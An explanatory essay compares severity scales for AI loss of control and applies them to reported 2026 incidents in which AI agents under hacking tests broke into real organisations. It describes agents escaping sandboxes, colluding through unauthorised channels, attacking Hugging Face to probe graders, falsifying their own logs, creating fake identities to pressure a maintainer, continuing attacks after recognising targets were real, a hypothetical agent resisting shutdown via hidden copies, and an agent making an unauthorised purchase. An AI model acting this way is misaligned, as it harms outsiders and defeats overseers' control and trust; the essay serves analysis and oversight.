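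In one published scenario from the middle group, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time. Stix and colleagues illustrate deviation with real events, including the database that a coding agent deleted and a purchase by OpenAI's agent Operator. The user had asked Operator only to find the cheapest option, and OpenAI had trained it to ask before buying anything.

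Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in losses, or a score of 62. They based this on a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A loss like Knight's would fall below the first threshold and above the second, so the choice of threshold affects how it is classified. Stix and colleagues say none of their boundaries is exact.

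A more serious weakness of the graph is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because the published scenarios said little about how long the harm would last. They consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 cases. But this puts every point on one diagonal line, so the graph can't show an event that is terrible but brief, or mild but almost impossible to stop. A second axis would be most useful for these events.

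They also infer from the empty bottom corner of the graph that writers reserve "loss of control" for large events. The evidence for this is limited, because there are only 12 scenarios and people who write detailed scenarios about the future dangers of AI have little reason to describe one that costs $5,000. The finding does show that researchers who worry about loss of control mostly have something much worse than a deleted database in mind.

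### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

IST's scale uses behaviour as a warning of what may come. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted it from a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts first list what to watch for. These are the indicators, and an indication is evidence that one of them is happening. The report draws on four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two simulated crises.

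It lists seven indicators:

- Scheming is the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal by a system that appears aligned.
- Manipulation includes finding vulnerable users or poorly supervised settings and exploiting them.
- Deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs, by false statements or by leaving out important information.
- Self-preserving behaviour includes avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
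- Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining things such as accounts, permissions or data beyond the system's authorised limits.
- Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of the wrong objective, as with the video-game agent that ran past the coin.
- Model and behaviour drift is a gradual weakening of safe behaviour as people use and update a system.

The warning levels depend on where these behaviours appear, how often, and in what combinations. The report refers to five levels, but there are six including the baseline.

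| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different real uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
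| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

The most important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the two levels differ mainly in whether people can still reverse what is happening. At Level 3 they can intervene and correct the system's course, but at Level 4 that ability may start to break down, and the system may already be working against the safety mechanisms.

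A level can describe either a single incident or the evidence from the whole world. Level 1 describes all the evidence, because it requires that nobody has seen the behaviour in real use. But one criterion for Level 4 is that several indicators appear "in a single case". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level the world has reached.

### A mild case and a severe one

Suppose a school uses an AI agent to book rooms, and the head teacher has told it to keep the sports hall free on Fridays. A dance teacher asks the agent for a large room on Friday. The booking system blocks the hall from being booked for a class, so the agent enters the class as "floor maintenance", which the system allows. A caretaker notices the next morning. The office withdraws the agent's booking rights, and the school spends $200 moving another event.

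On Apollo's scale this is a deviation, with a score of about 16. On IST's scale it is an isolated incident in real use, which suggests Level 2. The agent got around a restriction and left a false record, but one false label is weak evidence of the systematic deception the indicator describes. If the office found dozens of false labels in the records, the case might show both deception and goal misgeneralisation. That would be enough for Level 3, although the school would still have lost only $200.

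In a severe hypothetical case, 40 ports use one AI agent to schedule their ships and cranes. The agent begins to move containers as fast as possible, whether or not they are going to the right place. When engineers try to switch it off, it restores itself from copies in accounts it has already opened with several cloud computing companies. Meanwhile, it sends port managers false reports of normal traffic. Engineers need five weeks to close the accounts and replace the ports' servers, and the delays cost $20 billion.

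This is a bounded loss of control, with a score of about 70. People could contain it, but only slowly and at great expense. The agent shows self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition and deception in a single case, so the event is at least Level 4 on IST's scale. It would probably be Level 5 during the five weeks, because ordinary corrections had failed and the effects were spreading through critical infrastructure.

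The scales differ most on the first day. The delays might have cost only $2 million by then, and nobody could know whether the final cost would be $20 million or $20 billion. A classification based on that final cost would do little to help a port manager deciding whether to shut down the whole network. The hidden copies and false reports would already justify an alarm under IST's scale, if someone had found them.

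### Do graded scales help?

A critic could say that a "deviation" is just a bug, and Stix and colleagues largely agree when the event is small. They argue that deviations are not loss of control at all, and the rest of their report uses "loss of control" only for the other two degrees. Having a separate name for small events lets an official take an incident seriously without announcing that humanity is losing control of AI. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms would make people sceptical of the real danger.

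The category is still very broad. Some deviations may be what Stix and colleagues call "canaries in the coal mine", but a scale based on cost can't identify them. A shop's AI agent misprinting a price list might cost more than the school agent's false booking, yet the school's case deserves a closer look because the agent worked around a restriction and left a misleading record. The five questions are more useful than cost for choosing which small incidents to investigate.

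Cost can also mislead at the upper boundary. If Knight's trading system had been an AI system and had lost a little over three times as much, the cost would have put the event above the threshold for bounded loss of control, even though the fault was the same. The taxonomy therefore works best for events that people already have reason to regard as loss of control, and works poorly for deciding whether something was an ordinary software failure.

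Ordinary bugs are harder to exclude from IST's scale, even though it is based on behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. They classify this as goal misgeneralisation because the models pursued the goal of completing the code but not that of making it secure. Human programmers also write insecure code, and people don't usually describe this as their employers losing control of them. Yet similar flaws in many products could meet a criterion for Level 3, a consistent pattern across different uses.

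The two groups also disagree about the coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025. Stix and colleagues call the incident a deviation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the agent then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that recovery was impossible. They see deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. A case with these three indicators, concealment and measurable harm would meet several criteria for Level 4. But people recovered the data, so the case ranks lower by Verma's test of whether they could reverse the damage.

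The lower rating seems more reasonable. The fake records show that something worse than a mistaken deletion happened, but not that the agent made them to avoid correction. A language model can also produce false data because it is trying to complete a task or has lost track of what is real. To choose between these explanations, investigators would need to repeat the situation with changes, such as telling the agent in advance that a backup exists.

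Strict loss of control raises the opposite objection, that people could recognise it only when it was too late. If the test is whether anyone will ever be able to contain the harm, nobody can be sure of the answer while containment is still possible, and if the outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to classify it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that people may lose control gradually and that it may be hard to say when they lost it. The category therefore can't serve as a warning, but it can still help with planning. A strict loss of control could begin in one country and would affect all of them, so Stix and colleagues argue that every government has an interest in preventing other countries from causing one.

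Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give a more practical reason for grades. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence in many small steps, and a single threshold would give officials nothing to act on until the end. Grades let a government or company decide in advance what to do at each stage, as countries already do for terrorism and pandemics. For instance, a company might increase monitoring after an isolated incident and withdraw an agent's permissions once several indicators appeared together.

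People could still respond too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 companies may already be using the dangerous systems on a large scale, and that the systems may act faster than people can react. They also admit that future systems could escape control in ways that the seven indicators don't cover, so a low reading is reassuring only if people are monitoring the right things. People can also ignore the warnings they get, as Knight did when it received 97 automatic emails about its fault before the market opened and acted on none of them.

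## The AI incidents of summer 2026 under each definition

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The testers meant the agents to attack only practice targets, but in most of the incidents the agents reached the internet and entered computer systems that belonged to somebody else. The incidents differed more than the headlines suggested. The agents got out in different ways, their written reasoning differed, and some were much easier to stop than others. These differences affect which definitions each incident meets.

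### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began a round of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets software with a known weakness and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness in a program will let anyone in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's targets can't be beaten in the intended way. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI let all three examine its records of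 the incident.

Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to earn a passing score. One found it could leave messages for other agents on an internal service that supplied them all with software, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

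The agents broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding clues about how their work would be graded. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. However, some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool or tamper with this grader. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI confirms that the extra effort did not improve their scores.

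The agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It announced the intrusion on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents had gained full administrator access to a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and a day later it connected the activity to Hugging Face.

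Like Knight Capital, OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed this late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service that carried the messages. The staff who repaired it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so they fixed the security hole they could see, wiped the messages as a side effect, and let the tests restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

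### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to four patterns. One is reward hacking. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Another is persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

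The third pattern is unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a shared task, and believes the habit spread to agents that had no permission to work together. Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

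OpenAI also blames the reduced safeguards in its tests. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A drop that large suggests that the same model can be fairly safe in one setting and dangerous in another. OpenAI also calculates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is generous, because OpenAI made it after an investigation had shown what to look for.

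### What the METR and Redwood investigators found

The agents' written reasoning gives some evidence of what they were trying to do. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Ninety-seven mentioned getting access to the grader or information about it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Learning about the grader was the main motive for around 60 percent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators had little time to check the labels, so the order of the motives is more reliable than the exact figures.

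The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do. The investigators found no case in which an agent decided that breaking into Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it.

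A few agents held back, but no agent tried to alert a human. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea, but both agents continued the attack.

Some agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 20 percent showed clear interest in this, and about 7 percent of the records contained false entries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader, not people, but the same methods may well deceive people too.

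The investigation had considerable limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and most of the later attack on its own network. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that any removal of information important to their conclusions is noted.

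Wijk and colleagues also received far too much to read: about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them very long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI paid them no fee but supplied computing credits worth roughly $400,000. The investigators add that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

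The basic facts are fairly well established. The counts of agents and messages come from a copy of the message board, and OpenAI quotes separate examples of agents writing that they were out of bounds. The claims about motive are weaker. A model's written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, such as the Replit agent's remark about panic, but it may still omit or misstate what led to an action.

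### Anthropic's and Meta's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents the company found, which involved six runs. In each incident, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems.

All three happened in exercises from Irregular, an outside company that builds tests of hacking ability. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the internet connected. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to get out, but Anthropic's did not.

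The three models then behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. In four separate runs it broke into the company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. At some point in every run its reasoning recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop the attack for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of code, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had reasoned earlier that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that the internet was simulated.
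- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that its target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). This was a reasonable first view, because the testers had misinformed the model and targets in such exercises normally look realistic.

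Anthropic later changed its view and, in a fuller assessment, attributed the incidents to two forms of misalignment. It calls one biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could do harm. The assessment adds a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. A search of about 481 million further records found no other case as serious.

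The change rests mainly on experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the original run and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual results from the run without the history, were much more likely to judge that the results came from a real system. The information was therefore available to the model, and the statement that everything was simulated probably explained its actions less well than Anthropic first thought. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

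When Anthropic used the same method to rerun the research model from points in its record, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance. The results were somewhat better for Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often once the record contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but there is less reason to think they would have stopped Mythos 5.

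Anthropic says it found no agents working together, no attempts to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. METR has agreed to investigate independently for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

Meta's incident became public in early August. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed Irregular for a misconfiguration that accidentally connected the model to the internet. Irregular replied that Anthropic had already disclosed this problem, and that it involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Neither statement establishes whether the model had evidence that its target was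 real. Anthropic changed its interpretation of its own incidents when it investigated that question, so Meta's explanation may also be incomplete.

More cases came out in the autumn. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of what he calls accidental cyberattacks, records that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's tests. Google said the model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real. Google had known about the intrusions since July but did not think they warranted disclosure. The list of summer incidents therefore depends partly on which companies looked for incidents and chose to publish what they found.

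### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's testers had deliberately given their agents internet access. The institute wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do, so it also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), gives the total as 17, but that is AISI's figure for Mythos 5 alone.

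In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project, apparently because it mistook the project for part of the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but warns that in several cases this was because a person was careful, not because of any technical barrier.

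This is stronger evidence of deception than a false statement on its own, because the agent created several false impressions that supported one another and adapted them when somebody objected. According to Willison's account of AISI's technical paper, it also planned to delay a supporting comment from its second identity so that the comment would look independent. AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agent had concluded that the maintainer was a real person.

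AISI also reports that faulty instructions sometimes led an agent to believe no permitted solution existed. This resembles the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

### Rogue AI, human error or a warning

News reports readily used the word "rogue". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, applied it to OpenAI's agents, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, wrote that Meta's had "gone rogue" too. Scientific American's article on the AISI test was titled *AI agents went rogue again*. These uses are all correct in the popular sense, because the agents did things that the people running them did not want. PBS's *Anthropic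 says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) used the word more selectively, calling OpenAI's models "rogue" in its opening sentence but Anthropic's simply "models".

The companies that ran tests with Irregular emphasised human error, and much of the evidence supports this reading. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned, and the same is presumably true of Meta's. Willison considers it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, since they had open internet access and no filters.

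Human error explains less about OpenAI's case, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Even in Anthropic's tests, the open connection explains only how a model could reach an outside company's computers, not why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had concluded in its reasoning that the company was real. Human error and the model's behavior can both be causes, in which case both the connection and the model would need fixing.

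Others compared the Hugging Face attack to cheating on an exam. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass a test, and as completing a task without malicious intent. The later investigation supports the claim about intent, but it found that the agents already had the answers. They behaved more like a candidate who has a stolen answer sheet and breaks into the exam board's offices to read the marking rules, fearing that the examiner will want to see the working.

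Comparing the agents to exam cheats makes their motive easy to understand, but it makes their conduct sound milder than it was. Unlike most exam cheats, OpenAI's agents worked in a group of 700, and some gathered information for the others by running experiments that were likely to make themselves fail. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. A narrow goal had led to behaviour that researchers worry about in systems with much broader goals.

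IST rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2 on its warning scale, mainly because agents in all of them had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It considered the AISI case the most worrying because the agent had used technical skill and also manipulated people. IST also found that the incidents shared three conditions: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. It published the rating on 6 August, almost three weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators described how the agents had organised themselves.

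OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It argues that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It expects many other models, including open ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. The term "warning shot" suits OpenAI in one respect, because it implies that the incident fell short of "real loss of control", which the company says future abilities could allow. But OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, which is expensive and suggests that it took the warning seriously.

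Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, is more pessimistic. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it "might be the last one we get". The way people discovered the agents partly supports this view. The agents crashed one service, tripped alarms at two companies and left tens of thousands of messages where staff could read them. A later group that was better at hiding might give no such warning.

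How close the attack came to an AI takeover, in which AI systems would hold power that people could not take back, depends on which of the missing requirements one thinks are hard to meet. Hundreds of agents had divided up the work, followed coordinators they had never been told to obey, and entered two companies' networks while acknowledging that they had no permission. But they were trying to pass a test that they misunderstood, and the most important coordinators disappeared when their runs ended. Someone who thinks ability is the main obstacle could reasonably conclude that the agents already had much of what a takeover requires, while someone who thinks it would also require a lasting goal of gaining power will find little sign of one here. The investigators were not asked whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, so their report can't settle the disagreement.

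### How the incidents fit the definitions

The table applies the three causes of "rogue AI", METR's definition of a rogue deployment and the two severity scales to the main incidents. IST gave its Level 2 rating to the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as a group. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions, and a question mark shows where people could reasonably disagree.

| Incident | Main cause | Rogue deployment? | Apollo Research's degree | IST's level |
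|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Goal pursuit | Yes? | Deviation | 2, perhaps 3 or 4? |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Goal pursuit, after a set-up error | No | Deviation | 2 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Goal pursuit, after a set-up error? | No | Deviation | 2, perhaps 3? |
| Anthropic, research model | Malfunction of the test set-up? | No | Deviation | 2 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Malfunction of the test set-up? | No | Deviation | Not rated, probably 2 |
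| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | Goal pursuit | No? | Deviation | 2, perhaps 3? |

Misuse does not appear in the table. The testers had told the agents to attack something, but nobody meant them to harm an outsider.

The cause is hardest to classify where a set-up error and a persistent agent both contributed. Mythos 5 found another way whenever something blocked it, which fits goal pursuit. If it had truly been misled about the internet, the incident would count as a mistake under Shah and colleagues' scheme, because the system would not have known that it was doing harm. But Anthropic's experiments suggest misalignment. The research model's case is less clear. It stopped on its own, which suggests that the set-up error was the main cause, but it usually did not stop in Anthropic's reruns. For Meta's model, the published facts support the set-up error as the cause but reveal little else.

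Whether the attack on Hugging Face was a rogue deployment depends on what counts as permission. OpenAI's staff had started every agent involved, so one could argue that all of them were running with permission. However, OpenAI had given permission for separate agents to work on separate tasks, but for several days they worked as an organised group with coordinators and a project of its own. Nobody had approved this, and the people in charge did not know about it. METR's definition refers to a set of agents, and OpenAI had authorised only the individual agents, so it seems better to count the attack as a rogue deployment.

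This reading risks making the definition too broad, because if permission lapses whenever agents do something unapproved, almost any agent that oversteps unnoticed becomes a rogue deployment. The Anthropic and Meta entries are "no" because each involved single agents doing their assigned exercise in the wrong place. AISI's case is less clear, since one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. But AISI had started all the runs and could end them within an hour, and the agents did not form anything like the group at OpenAI.

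If the attack on Hugging Face was a rogue deployment, it was a fragile one, which fits METR's assessment from earlier in the year. But METR had small deployments in mind, and a group of about 1,200 agents is not small.

On Apollo Research's scale, every incident is a deviation unless it cost more than about $1.4 billion, and nothing in the published accounts suggests losses that large. The entries are not very informative because they put an attack by 700 agents in the same category as an AI assistant that bought something without asking.

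IST's rating is the most open to dispute, and one can argue for a lower or a higher level. The argument for a lower level is that all the agents were taking part in tests, and indications that appear only in tests belong at Level 1. IST responds that the agents' actions affected real systems. This is persuasive, because a controlled test is supposed to contain its effects.

IST's own criteria suggest a higher level for both cases. Level 3 requires two or more indicators together. IST identifies two in the Hugging Face attack (unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation) and three in the AISI case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation). Level 4 requires three indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. AISI found no harm, so its case would stop at Level 3. The Hugging Face attack did cause harm, and the agents' work on falsifying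 their records, which became public after IST's rating, might count as both deception and concealment. The attack would then meet the criteria for Level 4. However, the false entries that investigators found were small trials, and people at both companies were able to shut the agents out. Level 3 is probably the best fit for both cases.

The definitions of loss of control give more uniform results. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, none of the incidents qualifies, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Under a literal reading of the EU's Code of Practice, the OpenAI incident does qualify, because staff could not "reliably direct" agents that were taking orders from one another. The AISI incident probably qualifies too.

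None of these incidents would count as a reportable loss of control under California's law, since nobody was injured. The law's separate provision on models that deceive their developers is harder to apply. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not cover ExploitGym, which was designed to test hacking. But OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive an automated grader that they wrongly thought was checking their work, and it is debatable whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI.

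## Whether calling an AI rogue misleads the public

By August 2026, people were arguing about the word "rogue" as well as the incidents. Critics say that the word suggests a machine with a mind chose to disobey, that it shifts blame away from companies, and that it repeats the way those companies describe their products. These claims are independent, but all concern anthropomorphism, the habit of describing something non-human as though it had human thoughts, wishes or feelings.

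### The Associated Press's guidance

The Associated Press (AP) is an American news agency whose Stylebook is a standard reference for journalists. On 23 September 2026, AP reminded writers on the Stylebook's social media account that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand", and told them to avoid language that gives the systems human characteristics (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). AP wants journalists to focus instead on a system's function and performance, its makers, and the people it might affect, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*.

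Most of this advice dates from August 2023, when AP first published guidance on covering AI (Fortune, 2023). *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) advised journalists to avoid giving AI human characteristics or gendered pronouns, and to remember that people with their own biases and aims build these systems. AP Stylebook's *AI*, a university guide that reproduces the entries, gives the reason that AI systems lack thoughts and feelings, although their responses can make them seem to have both. In May 2026, AP added an entry on "AI agent" that advises writers to explain what the agent is for (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*).

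The September post went further than the earlier entry by also denying that AI systems want or understand anything. This is more controversial, because "want" and "understand" are easier to define by behaviour than "feel". Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make such confident claims about metaphysics. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs "clearly think and understand", and that any definition of thinking is flawed if it excludes systems that can independently solve Millennium Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wrote that "we routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment", and pointed out that an AP film review had described the fictional robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving.

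All three work for companies that benefit when AI seems impressive, but Shevlin's point doesn't depend on who makes it. People say that a car doesn't want to start without misleading anyone. AP's practical advice is also sound, whether or not its statement about AI minds is true, because a reader who learns who built a system and what it did is better informed than one who learns only that it "went rogue". The word "rogue" doesn't appear in the guidance, at least as these articles quote it. A writer who uses it to mean behaviour outside the expected limits, as in Merriam-Webster's example of the stadium eagle, could still follow AP's rule.

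### Whether "rogue" implies a mind

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, has been a prominent critic of the phrase. In the Fortune column *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Seth's view that such language makes controlling AI "much harder than it already is". Seth accepted that people naturally talk this way about complicated systems, but told the BBC that Anthropic's agents had not rebelled; they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

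Both "doing what they were told" and "went rogue" leave out part of what happened. The testers had told the models to attack something, but nobody told Claude Opus 4.7 to continue after it had recognised in its reasoning that a company was real. Anthropic later blamed both misalignment and the test set-up.

The argument grew at the end of August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the Hugging Face attack in what he called plain English. It described three successive "secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Seth called this "dangerously misleading" within a day. Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies needed much better testing and sandboxes, but he objected to describing the agents in human terms. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading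 account*, Marcus (2026) sided with Seth and argued that Patel's account mixes good material with bad, so that readers can't tell which is which.

The best reply to Seth is Dennett's example of a chess computer. Dennett called predicting a system's behaviour from its supposed goals the "intentional stance", and a person can take this stance towards a chess program without believing that the program feels anything.

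Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, applies this argument to the attack on Hugging Face. The facts are consistent with saying either that OpenAI's agents decided to work together to achieve their goals or that training had conditioned algorithms to take certain actions. But someone who expects AI agents to behave roughly like people would also expect them to divide up work, argue, and sometimes sacrifice their own results for the group, while someone who thinks of them only as programs needs a separate explanation for each of these behaviors. Goedecke adds that describing agents in human terms need not involve any claim about inner states, just as people say that Amazon "wants" something or "is afraid of" a rival, although a company has no feelings.

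Explaining behaviour after the fact is easier than predicting it, and comparing the agents to humans would also have led to some bad predictions. People who already had the answers to a test would probably have handed them in. If more than a thousand employees had been planning a break-in, one of them would very likely have told a manager, but none of OpenAI's agents tried to alert a human.

In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio gives an explanation that fits this last fact better: "1,200 agents" really means one model run 1,200 times (strictly two models, though one accounted for about 95 percent of the agents). Running a model a thousand times may give a thousand chances to catch a mistake, but every run may also make the same mistake. So knowing how the system works can improve a prediction, even for someone who normally thinks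 in terms of goals.

In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which treats an AI as human-like in order to predict what it will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats it as human in every respect. The strong kind can make people too relaxed as well as too frightened. For example, someone might assume that an AI won't go to great lengths for a stupid test because no human would, but OpenAI's agents did.

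This defence works for talk about goals, but less well for "rogue". If an engineer says that an agent is trying to find out how a grader will mark its work, a colleague can predict that it will look for the grader's files and can protect them. If the engineer says "the agent has gone rogue", they haven't identified a goal, so the colleague can't tell what to protect. The engineer has reported that the agent did something unwanted and that they disapprove of it.

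Technical definitions of "rogue" specify behaviour or circumstances, so they don't require an AI to have a mind. METR's "rogue deployment", for example, refers to agents running without human knowledge or permission, which an investigator can look for without settling what the agents experience. But headlines that use the word usually don't include the definition.

### Whether it takes the blame off companies

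Ahmed's main concern is that human responsibility for building AI agents "dissipates" if the public believes that they act autonomously, which he argues is convenient for the companies. He borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California. At a conference in Barcelona earlier in the year, Crawford described a "shell game" in which the designer, the company that deploys a system, its business customers and its end users can all say that they don't yet know who is responsible.

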